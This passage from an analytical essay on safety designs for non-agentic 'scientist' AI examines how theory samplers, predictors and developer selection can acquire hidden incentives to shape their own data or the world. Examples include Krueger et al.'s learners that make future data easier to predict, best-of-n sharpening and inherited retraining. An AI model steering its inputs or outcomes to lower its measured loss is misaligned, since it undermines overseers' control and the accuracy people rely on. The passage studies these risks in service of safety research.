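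The comparison with separate explorers also depends on how one counts network updates. On the ring and peptide tasks, Dall'Antonia and colleagues gave every method the same total number of updates. In a method with two networks, half of these went to the explorer, so the main sampler got half as many as it would have alone. On the sequence tasks, every method ran for the same number of training rounds, so a method with two networks made twice as many updates.

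### A predictor that makes its own data easier

Machine learning systems can also influence their future data through the outside world. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that predicts what users will click. It can improve its accuracy by learning to predict its users better or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

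In a minimal test of this, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each if the learner ignores its effect on later numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other is no longer random at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the later error from that randomness, so it lowers the total error if the later error would have been larger than the increase.

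Ordinary gradient descent learned to predict zero, because each update treated the current data as fixed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the loss function hadn't changed, this could produce high rates of failure, in which learners chose the prediction that made their later data easier. They call such an incentive hidden when the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it, and warn that a seemingly harmless change to training can reveal it. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment fixed the failures in the simple tests but didn't work well in a simulated recommender.

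The sampler and the predictor appear to share a structure, though this is an inference, since neither paper compares them. Each could lower its measured error by changing the data it will be measured on, and the ordinary gradient omits that effect. They differ mainly in where their data come from. A theory sampler that avoids B changes only which theories a program scores, so even the full gradient wouldn't reward it for influencing a laboratory. The full gradient would do so if the laboratory's reactions fed back into the loss, which is the kind of loop that consequence-invariant training is meant to exclude.

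The result on population-based training also suggests a risk for developers who use the standard update. Suppose they train ten samplers and keep the one with the lowest average loss on its own output. A nearly correct sampler that outputs A, B and C 59%, 31% and 10% of the time, with Z at 10, has an average loss of about 0.0005. A collapsed sampler that always outputs A, with Z at 6, has a loss of zero, so the developers would keep it instead. Their selection rule rewards avoiding B and C even though no gradient did. Testing all ten samplers on the same paths, drawn by a rule that none of them controls, would remove this advantage as long as some of the paths lead to B or C.

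## What happens when the network scores its own theories and people keep the best?

The examples so far used given scores of 6, 3 and 1 and mostly left out what people do with the samples. In practice, a program or a network must calculate the scores, and people choose which samples to use and which trained networks to keep. Each of these steps can introduce maximization, even if the matching loss stays the same.

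### When the score is an estimate

The prior is the easy factor in a theory's score to calculate, since a program can count the bits in the theory's description. The likelihood, the other factor, is harder when a theory leaves details unspecified. If B doesn't specify how much of the drug each patient absorbed, the probability of the data under B is an average over all the amounts they might have absorbed. For a theory about a large part of the world, no computer could go through all the possibilities. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine, the network that answers questions, could estimate the likelihood instead.

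They expect these estimates to be too low for theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. A detailed theory often makes the data probable only under a few settings of the unobserved quantities, and a network with limited computing power may not find them. Their example is quantum physics, whose equations predict small systems well but require too much computation for large molecules. A sampler using estimated likelihoods would then give more probability to the approximations of chemistry, and for still larger systems to the concepts of biology. Scientists often want this, but it is also selection among theories, because a theory loses probability for the computation it requires, regardless of whether it is wrong.

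A common way to estimate a likelihood is to replace the true distribution over the unobserved quantities with a simpler one, q. Then

estimated log likelihood = true log likelihood − KL(q, true distribution)

The divergence is never negative, so the estimate is never too high. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) points out that most other methods offer no such guarantee, so they may overrate some theories.

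Underrating theories does harm only when the gaps are unequal. If the gap is 1.10 for B and zero for A and C, B's estimated score falls from 3 to 1, and a perfect matching sampler outputs B 12.5% of the time instead of 30%. Adding 1.6 bits to B's description would have the same effect. *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors* (2022) also interprets errors in approximate inference as changes of prior. In one of its cases, the approximation can't represent a correlation that the data imply, and it behaves as if the prior had contained a correlation that cancels the implied one.

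A gap can also be large for reasons unrelated to a theory's quality. In *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks in which many parameter settings fit the data equally well. The true distribution over parameters then has many peaks, which a single bell curve can't cover. A theory with five interchangeable hidden causes would have a similar problem, since there are 120 ways to label them. An approximation that covers only one of 120 equal, well-separated peaks underestimates the likelihood by a factor of 120, or almost 7 bits. Kurle and colleagues also show that this extra gap vanishes as the approximation reverts to the prior. Training that maximizes the estimated likelihood can therefore favour an approximation that learns little from the data.

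The penalty on theories that need a lot of computation can make the network miss a real agent. The network has to model what a technician knows and wants to work out how likely the liver measurements are if the technician is altering them. Suppose the correct probabilities are two thirds for tampering and one third for a faulty instrument. If the network estimates the likelihood under tampering at only a quarter of its true value, the two probabilities are reversed. Limited computing power may help against the malign programs discussed earlier, but it also puts accurate theories about dishonest people at a disadvantage.

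### A language model that proposes and a program that scores

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) keeps the proposer and the scorer separate. A user describes a problem in plain words, and a language model writes about a thousand candidate statistical models as short programs. For each program that runs, a Monte Carlo method samples the unknown quantities, and a tighter version of the bound above estimates the likelihood. The system then averages the models' predictions, weighted by estimated likelihood. The weights don't include a prior because the language model already proposes each candidate with its prior probability.

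One user had recorded 22 days of weather, with rain on 8 of them including the last three, and wanted a forecast for the next day. An unweighted average of the candidate models gave a 57% chance of rain. The weighted average gave 79%, because most of the weight went to a single model that captured dependence over several days. In a problem about opinion polls, one model received nearly all the weight, and the result was not obviously better than the unweighted average. In a coin-flipping problem, many models contributed.

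Averaging over a posterior can come close to picking one theory, and the scorer's errors then matter a great deal. If two theories have equal prior probability and one has a log likelihood 3 units higher, it should get 95% of the weight. If the scorer underestimates that theory's log likelihood by 5 units and gets the rival's exactly right, the theory gets 12%.

The language model that proposes candidates can also introduce errors. If it writes a candidate once in a thousand attempts, 1,024 proposals will omit that candidate 36% of the time, even if the data would give it most of the weight. Domke shows that the number of proposals needed for a given accuracy grows with a measure of the mismatch between the prior and the posterior. This measure is largest when the language model rarely writes a candidate that the data strongly support.

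### The loop between proposer and scorer

In the 2025 proposal, each network also helps train the other. The inference machine scores the world model's theories, and those theories supply synthetic examples for training the inference machine. If the world model seldom outputs theory B, the inference machine gets little training on B. It may then underestimate B's likelihood, which makes the world model output B even less often.

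A toy calculation shows how far this could go. Let s be B's current share of the samples, and suppose the scorer finds a fraction s/(s + k) of B's likelihood, so that k is the share at which it finds half. A and C keep their scores of 6 and 1. In each round, the scorer trains on the latest samples, and the sampler then matches the new scores perfectly. B's share settles at

(3 − 7k)/10

With k = 0, the share is 30%, as it should be. With k = 0.1 it is 23%, and with k = 0.3 it is 9%. When k is above about 0.43, B disappears. The matching loss is zero after every round because the sampler exactly matches the scores it receives.

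The link between practice and accuracy is an invented assumption, and a scorer that generalizes well from A and C to B would weaken the loop. Training the scorer on theories from other sources would also help. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system evaluate all existing human theories as hypotheses. They say this can't guarantee finding better theories, but it ensures that the system doesn't overlook one a scientist has already proposed.

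*GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (Hu, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this loop, in which a GFlowNet is trained together with the model that scores its output. In one application, the GFlowNet proposes a parse tree for each sentence, and a grammar scores it. Training alternates between moving the GFlowNet towards the posterior under the current grammar and changing the grammar to raise the scores of the trees that the GFlowNet proposes.

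The second step, maximization, can make a sampler's omission correct by changing the scorer. Suppose a sampler outputs only A, and the scorer can learn its prior. The priors of A, B and C start at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the scorer moves halfway towards the sampler's output, they become 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and B's correct share falls from 30% to 14%. Once the scorer has moved all the way, outputting only A is exactly right.

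Hu and colleagues warn that a GFlowNet sampler that fails to keep up with the changing posterior can bias the scorer and produce degenerate solutions. They therefore update the scorer only when the sampler's average loss is below a threshold. This helps when the sampler is slow, but a collapsed sampler can still have a low loss on its own output. A second remedy is to generate explanations and data from the scoring model, then train the sampler to recover the explanation behind each piece of data. This pushes the sampler to cover all the explanations, but it may help little if the generated data don't resemble the real data.

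Both of Bengio's designs assume a fixed prior, so the scorer can't adapt its prior to the sampler, but it can still misestimate likelihoods.

### Proposing questions instead of answers

The 2026 design instead uses an Explainer to propose statements and a Predictor to evaluate them. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

This division removes one kind of selection. The 2025 proposal suggests searching for short explanations that make an answer less uncertain. In the running example, the drug damages the liver only if claims p and q both hold. The explanation "q is false" is short and settles the question, but it has only a 60% chance of being true. A network rewarded for settling questions might output it every time and report no risk.

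In the 2026 design, the Explainer could propose q as a statement, but it couldn't decide that q is false. The Predictor would give q a 40% chance of being true and a 75% chance of damage if it is, so the answer would be 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%. If the Explainer proposed p instead, the Predictor would give p a 90% chance of being true and a one-third chance of damage if it is, which also gives 30%. When the Predictor's probabilities are consistent, the Explainer's choice of statement doesn't affect the answer.

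The choice of route matters when the Predictor's probabilities are inconsistent. If the Predictor wrongly put the chance of damage given q at 50%, going through q would give 20%, while going through p would still give 30%. An Explainer biased toward one answer could then pick the route that led to it. The training objective is meant to penalize such disagreements. But a Predictor that consistently underestimated the probability of B, arriving at 20% by both routes, would pass any consistency test, and the error could be detected only by comparing its predictions with the data.

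The design also requires the Explainer to propose some statements. If the data include a company's claim that its drug is safe, the Explainer has to propose "the drug is safe" for the Predictor to judge. It doesn't have to propose that a technician altered the measurements unless someone has claimed that.

### How much of a scoring error does matching absorb?

A single scoring mistake affects matching and maximizing differently. The table shows how often each kind of sampler would output theory C if the scorer overrated it. C's correct score is 1, and A and B keep their scores of 6 and 3.

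| C's estimated score | Matching | Maximizing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 0% |
| 6.5 | 42% | 100% |
| 30 | 77% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100% |

When the error raises C's score to 6.5, just above A's, a maximizing sampler switches entirely to C and loses any warning about the liver it might have had. A matching sampler outputs C 42% of the time and still outputs B 19% of the time. If the error raises C's score to 30, the matching sampler outputs B only 8% of the time. Matching reduces the error's effect but doesn't remove it, because C's odds are multiplied by the same factor as its score.

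Maximizing does better when errors are smaller. If C is wrongly scored 5, the maximizer's output doesn't change, but C's share under matching more than triples. Many small errors can also add up under matching. Suppose a million poor theories have scores that total 1, which should give them 9% of the samples. If the logarithms of their estimated scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, their total rises to about 7.4 and they get 42% of the samples. The highest estimated score among them would typically be about 0.02, so a maximizer would still output A. With a standard deviation of 4, the highest would typically be in the hundreds, and both methods would fail.

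How well distribution matching tolerates a faulty scorer therefore depends on whether the errors are concentrated in a few theories near the top or spread over a huge number of bad ones. A large theory space probably has both kinds of error.

### Keeping the best of several samples

A user who wants a better theory than the average sample can sharpen the distribution. One way is to raise the scores to a power β before training, and β = 4 gives A 94% of the samples. Another way, which needs no retraining, is to draw several theories from an exact sampler and keep the one with the highest score.

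| Samples drawn | A kept | B kept | C kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |

With five samples, the user gets A unless all five are B or C, which happens with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%. A matching sampler would need a β of about 6.6 to favour A over B as strongly. The network still matches the posterior perfectly, so no test of the network would show that almost all the theories reaching the laboratory are A.

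Keeping the best of n samples can make any theory at most n times as common, since the theory has to appear in one of the n draws. Raising β has no such limit. If the best theory has a probability of one in a million, the best of five samples will rarely be that theory, but a large enough β would make sampling it nearly certain.

Sharpening also undoes the protection against scoring errors. If the scorer mistakenly raises C's score to 6.5 and the sampler trains on that score, C makes up 42% of single samples. If the user then keeps the best of five by the same faulty score, they end up with C 93% of the time.

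Users may keep theories for reasons other than their scores. In an earlier example, publishing A, B and C attracted $1 million, $3 million and $6 million of funding, respectively. A laboratory that draws five theories from a perfect sampler and publishes the one that would attract the most funding would publish C 41% of the time, B 51% and A, the most probable theory, only 8%. Only people select for consequences here, and this doesn't make the network an agent, but the laboratory and the network together still behave as though they were seeking funding.

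### When one theory is enough

Sharpening is harmless when the only task is to find the best theory and the scores are reliable. A scientist writing a textbook or programming a simulator may need a single theory, and can use A while remembering that it has a 40% chance of being wrong.

It is usually better to average over the theories before choosing an action. Suppose approving the drug is worth 1 if it is safe and −10 if it damages the liver. Averaging over the posterior gives an expected value of 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the regulator should refuse. Under theory A alone, the value is +1. A sampler with β = 4 gives +0.35, so even moderate sharpening would reverse the decision.

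Choosing experiments also requires the rival theories. Bengio and colleagues propose a second GFlowNet that suggests experiments, favouring those expected to most reduce uncertainty about the theories. In the example, a conclusive test of q would provide 0.97 bits of information on average, and a test of p would provide 0.47. After sharpening with β = 4, the apparent value of testing q drops to 0.33 bits, because the sampler already assigns q a very low probability. A laboratory that relied on A alone would have no reason to run either test.

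Plans are the hardest outputs to average. Combining half of one plan with half of another may not work, so the user has to pick one. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that sampling high-probability plans might imitate reward maximization. It relies on a guardrail to estimate the chosen plan's harm, and that estimate should still average over theories.

### Choosing among trained networks

Developers usually try different settings, save many versions of a network and keep the one they prefer. The 2026 design's ban on consequence-dependent signals covers this choice, so developers may compare versions only by measurements on the fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues would set looser rules for the ordinary code around the network, which could choose among candidate answers by calibration, fixed test suites and explicit estimates of harm, provided that people can audit the criteria.

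The earlier proposal says developers could in principle even use reinforcement learning to tune the settings, because each network's environment would still be a static problem inside a computer. That is true of the tuning itself, but a fixed measurement may still carry information from the world. If customers complain about liver warnings, and the developers write new tests that a less cautious network passes more easily, then the consequences of one release influence the choice of the next network, even though each test is static.

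One such choice can apply only limited selection. If developers train ten networks independently and keep one, the chance that the one they keep is dangerous is at most ten times the chance for a single network, whatever rule they use, so the rarity bound grows by at most a factor of ten. A risk of one in a trillion, for example, becomes at most ten in a trillion.

Repeated selection can compound if each generation inherits from the last. Suppose the developers make ten slightly altered copies of the survivor, keep the best, and continue for ten rounds. This could raise the probability of a dangerous trait by a factor of at most 10^10, for example from one in a trillion to one in a hundred. Reaching that limit would require a selection rule that favoured the trait every time. If every generation starts from fresh random parameters, the limit stays at a factor of ten. In the experiments of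 Krueger and colleagues, the population-based training that exposed a hidden incentive did use inheritance between generations.

### Retraining on data that earlier outputs shaped

A theory sampler that never learned from new scientific data would soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues allow deployment results into the dataset only as ordinary records for a later training run. The earlier proposal describes this as a cycle in which people carry out experiments suggested by the theories, and the results improve the next set of theories.

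Whether retraining restores a signal about consequences depends on what passes from one generation to the next.

The most direct danger is that the laboratory above might train a new sampler to reproduce the theories it had published. The new sampler would output C 41% of the time, because of the money that C had brought in. If the laboratory again published the most fundable of five samples, C, originally the least probable theory, would make up 93% of its publications.

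The 2026 design avoids this by treating a publication as evidence instead of a target. The dataset would record that the laboratory published C. If the laboratory chose C only for its funding, the choice is equally likely whichever theory is true, so the posterior stays at 60%, 30% and 10%.

Even without selection for funding, developers would count the same evidence again in each generation if they used the previous generation's samples as the prior and kept the old data. In the running example, C would fall from 10% to 3.6% in the second generation and to 0.1% by the fifth, with no new observations. A and B would keep their ratio of two to one, because they fit the data equally well. Bengio's designs avoid the problem as long as each run starts from the original prior.

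Missing data are harder to deal with. Suppose an experiment gives a positive result 80% of the time if A is true and 50% of the time if B is true. A laboratory that believes A runs it ten times, gets five positive results and publishes only those. Setting C aside, A starts out twice as probable as B. A Predictor that took the five published results at face value would raise A's probability to 95%, while all ten results would lower it to 18%. The 2026 paper includes variables for how each observation came to be in the dataset, so in principle the Predictor could allow for selective publication, but it would still need evidence that the missing experiments took place. The paper requires data that nobody has curated adversarially, but ordinary enthusiasm for a favoured theory can also bias a dataset.

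In this case, the network's earlier outputs have influenced what the next network learns, but nothing has yet rewarded that influence. A new Predictor that starts from random parameters gains nothing from its predecessor's success in shaping the data, because every candidate in the new run trains on the same dataset. Steering can spread only if a trait that caused it survives into the next generation and developers prefer networks with that trait.

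Several ordinary practices would meet both conditions. A company might start each run from the previous network's parameters to save computation, keep the settings of its most profitable release, or drop a line of networks whose forecasts annoyed customers. No training run would contain a forbidden signal, but over several releases the company would select networks for their effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training the Predictor itself on interaction and downstream feedback would reintroduce this selection pressure. Their rules are stated for one run at a time, and a rule against inheriting parameters or settings from a network chosen for its results in the world would prevent much of the selection that happens between runs.

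The rarity bound has the same limit, because it depends on how common dangerous networks are where training starts. If a run starts from an earlier release's parameters, the developers would have to estimate that frequency again, after people have selected the starting network.
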